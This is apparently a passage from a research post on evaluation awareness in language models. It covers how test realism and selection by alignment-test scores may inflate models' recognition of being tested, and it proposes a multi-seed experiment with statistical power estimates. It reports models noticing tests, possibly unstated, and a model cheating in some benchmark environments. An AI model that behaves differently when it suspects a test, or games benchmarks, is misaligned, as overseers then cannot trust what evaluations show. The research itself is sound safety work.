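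Test realism, the last term in the sum, affects measured awareness enough to hide the other terms. In Sonnet 4.5's automated audits, awareness scores were about 25% higher without a filter that removed needlessly implausible messages. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a more realistic test environment, built on Petri, that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. This environment substantially reduced how often Claude models considered that they might be in a test. If a company makes its tests more realistic each year, awareness can rise while the measured rate stays flat. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is working to make its tests more realistic and thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

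Companies also drop tests that models recognise too easily. Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios, because the model often wrote that it was being tested and probably recognised many more cases without saying so. That decision was sensible, but it means full results are missing where awareness was highest.

Outsiders' tests offer a partial check on selection, since a company can't have chosen its models by tests it never ran. Fable 5.2's sensitivity to being told about a benchmark appeared in a scene from outside Anthropic. peralice also found that it almost never cheated in most environments of an unfinished outside benchmark, and cheated substantially in only two. So whatever changed in Fable 5.2 extends beyond Anthropic's own tests. The change might still be stronger on Anthropic's tests, and checking this would require running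 the same comparison on both sets.

### An experiment that could separate them

A research group could further train a published model many times with the same recipe, changing only the random seed. In the selection arm, it would run ten seeds, score the ten models on an alignment test and keep the best. In the random arm, it would keep one without looking at the scores. The group would repeat this for several rounds, starting each new round from the model kept in that arm. At the end, it would measure evaluation awareness in both arms on tests not used to choose the models.

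The random arm would show the effect of training without selection, and the difference between it and the selection arm would show what selection adds. These two effects are the two brackets in the first section's formula. To cover the mixed case, a third arm could also keep models at random, but add look-alike scenes to the training data whenever the kept model failed the alignment test. The difference between this arm and the ordinary random arm would measure the effect of the added scenes.

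The result is informative only if the experiment meets several conditions. Recognizing the test used for selection must improve a model's score on it, or selection won't favor awareness. Only the third arm's recipe should contain alignment scenes. The group should measure awareness in fresh rollouts, because reusing the rollouts from selection would include any luck that helped a model win. It must also continue training from the selected model's weights, because retraining from scratch would erase differences that come only from the seed. Testing inheritance through recipes would require candidates with slightly different recipes.

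A single lineage per arm would not be enough, because a randomly kept line also wanders. With full inheritance and a constant σ, R rounds of choosing the best of N add R × i(N) × r × σ on average. Chance alone moves a line by about σ√R. With L independent lines in each arm, the expected gap between the arms, divided by its standard error, is therefore roughly

i(N) × r × √(RL/2).

The spread σ cancels out of this ratio as long as the group measures awareness precisely. With ten candidates and an r of 0.3, the ratio reaches 2 when the product RL is about 38, for example with ten lines followed for four rounds. That takes about 400 training runs in the selection arm. The random arm takes only 40, because training one model is equivalent to training ten and picking one at random. If r is only 0.09, the previous section's estimate for very similar candidates, the selection arm needs more than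 4,000 runs. The ten-seed experiment from that section is therefore the sensible first step.

If awareness rose equally in both arms, the increase would come from the gradient, and choosing by test score would add little at that scale. If it rose only in the selection arm, the selection explanation would be right for that recipe. The most likely result may be a rise in both arms with a gap between them, and the size of the gap would matter more than its existence. With a σ of 10 points and an r of 0.3, four rounds would produce a gap of about 18 points, roughly as large as the whole rise in the o3 run. With a σ of 1 point and the same r, the gap would be less than 2 points.

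A gap only on the test used for choosing would mean that selection had favoured responses to that test's particular cues, while a gap on unused tests as well would point to a more general suspicion. The group could also give the selected models real tasks in a realistic setting, to find out whether they had become better at recognising tests or just more suspicious of everything. AISI has a method for this, in which it ran tasks from real use through its simulated environment, and models could not reliably tell the results from the original transcripts. If the selected models mentioned tests as often on such tasks as on tests, they would have become more suspicious without getting better at detecting tests.

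If awareness rose in neither arm, the experiment would reveal little about frontier models. The starting model might have been too weak, or its training tasks might have given it no reason to think about graders. If awareness fell in the selection arm relative to the random one, the selection test would be penalising it, which could happen if models misjudge what the testers want. The group could make use of this effect by adding a second selection arm, with a test on which recognising the evaluation is known to lower the score. The selection explanation predicts opposite changes in the two selection arms, while the gradient explanation predicts the same change in both. Opposite changes would be hard to explain without selection.

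A large company could answer part of the question without training new models. For past decisions where it saved all the candidates, it could give them the same awareness test and compare each chosen model with its group's average. A single decision would prove little. With ten candidates per decision and a correlation (r) of 0.3 between awareness and the score used to choose, the expected gap would be twice its standard error after about 19 decisions. If r were half as large because the company also weighed speed, cost and programming skill, it would need about 75.
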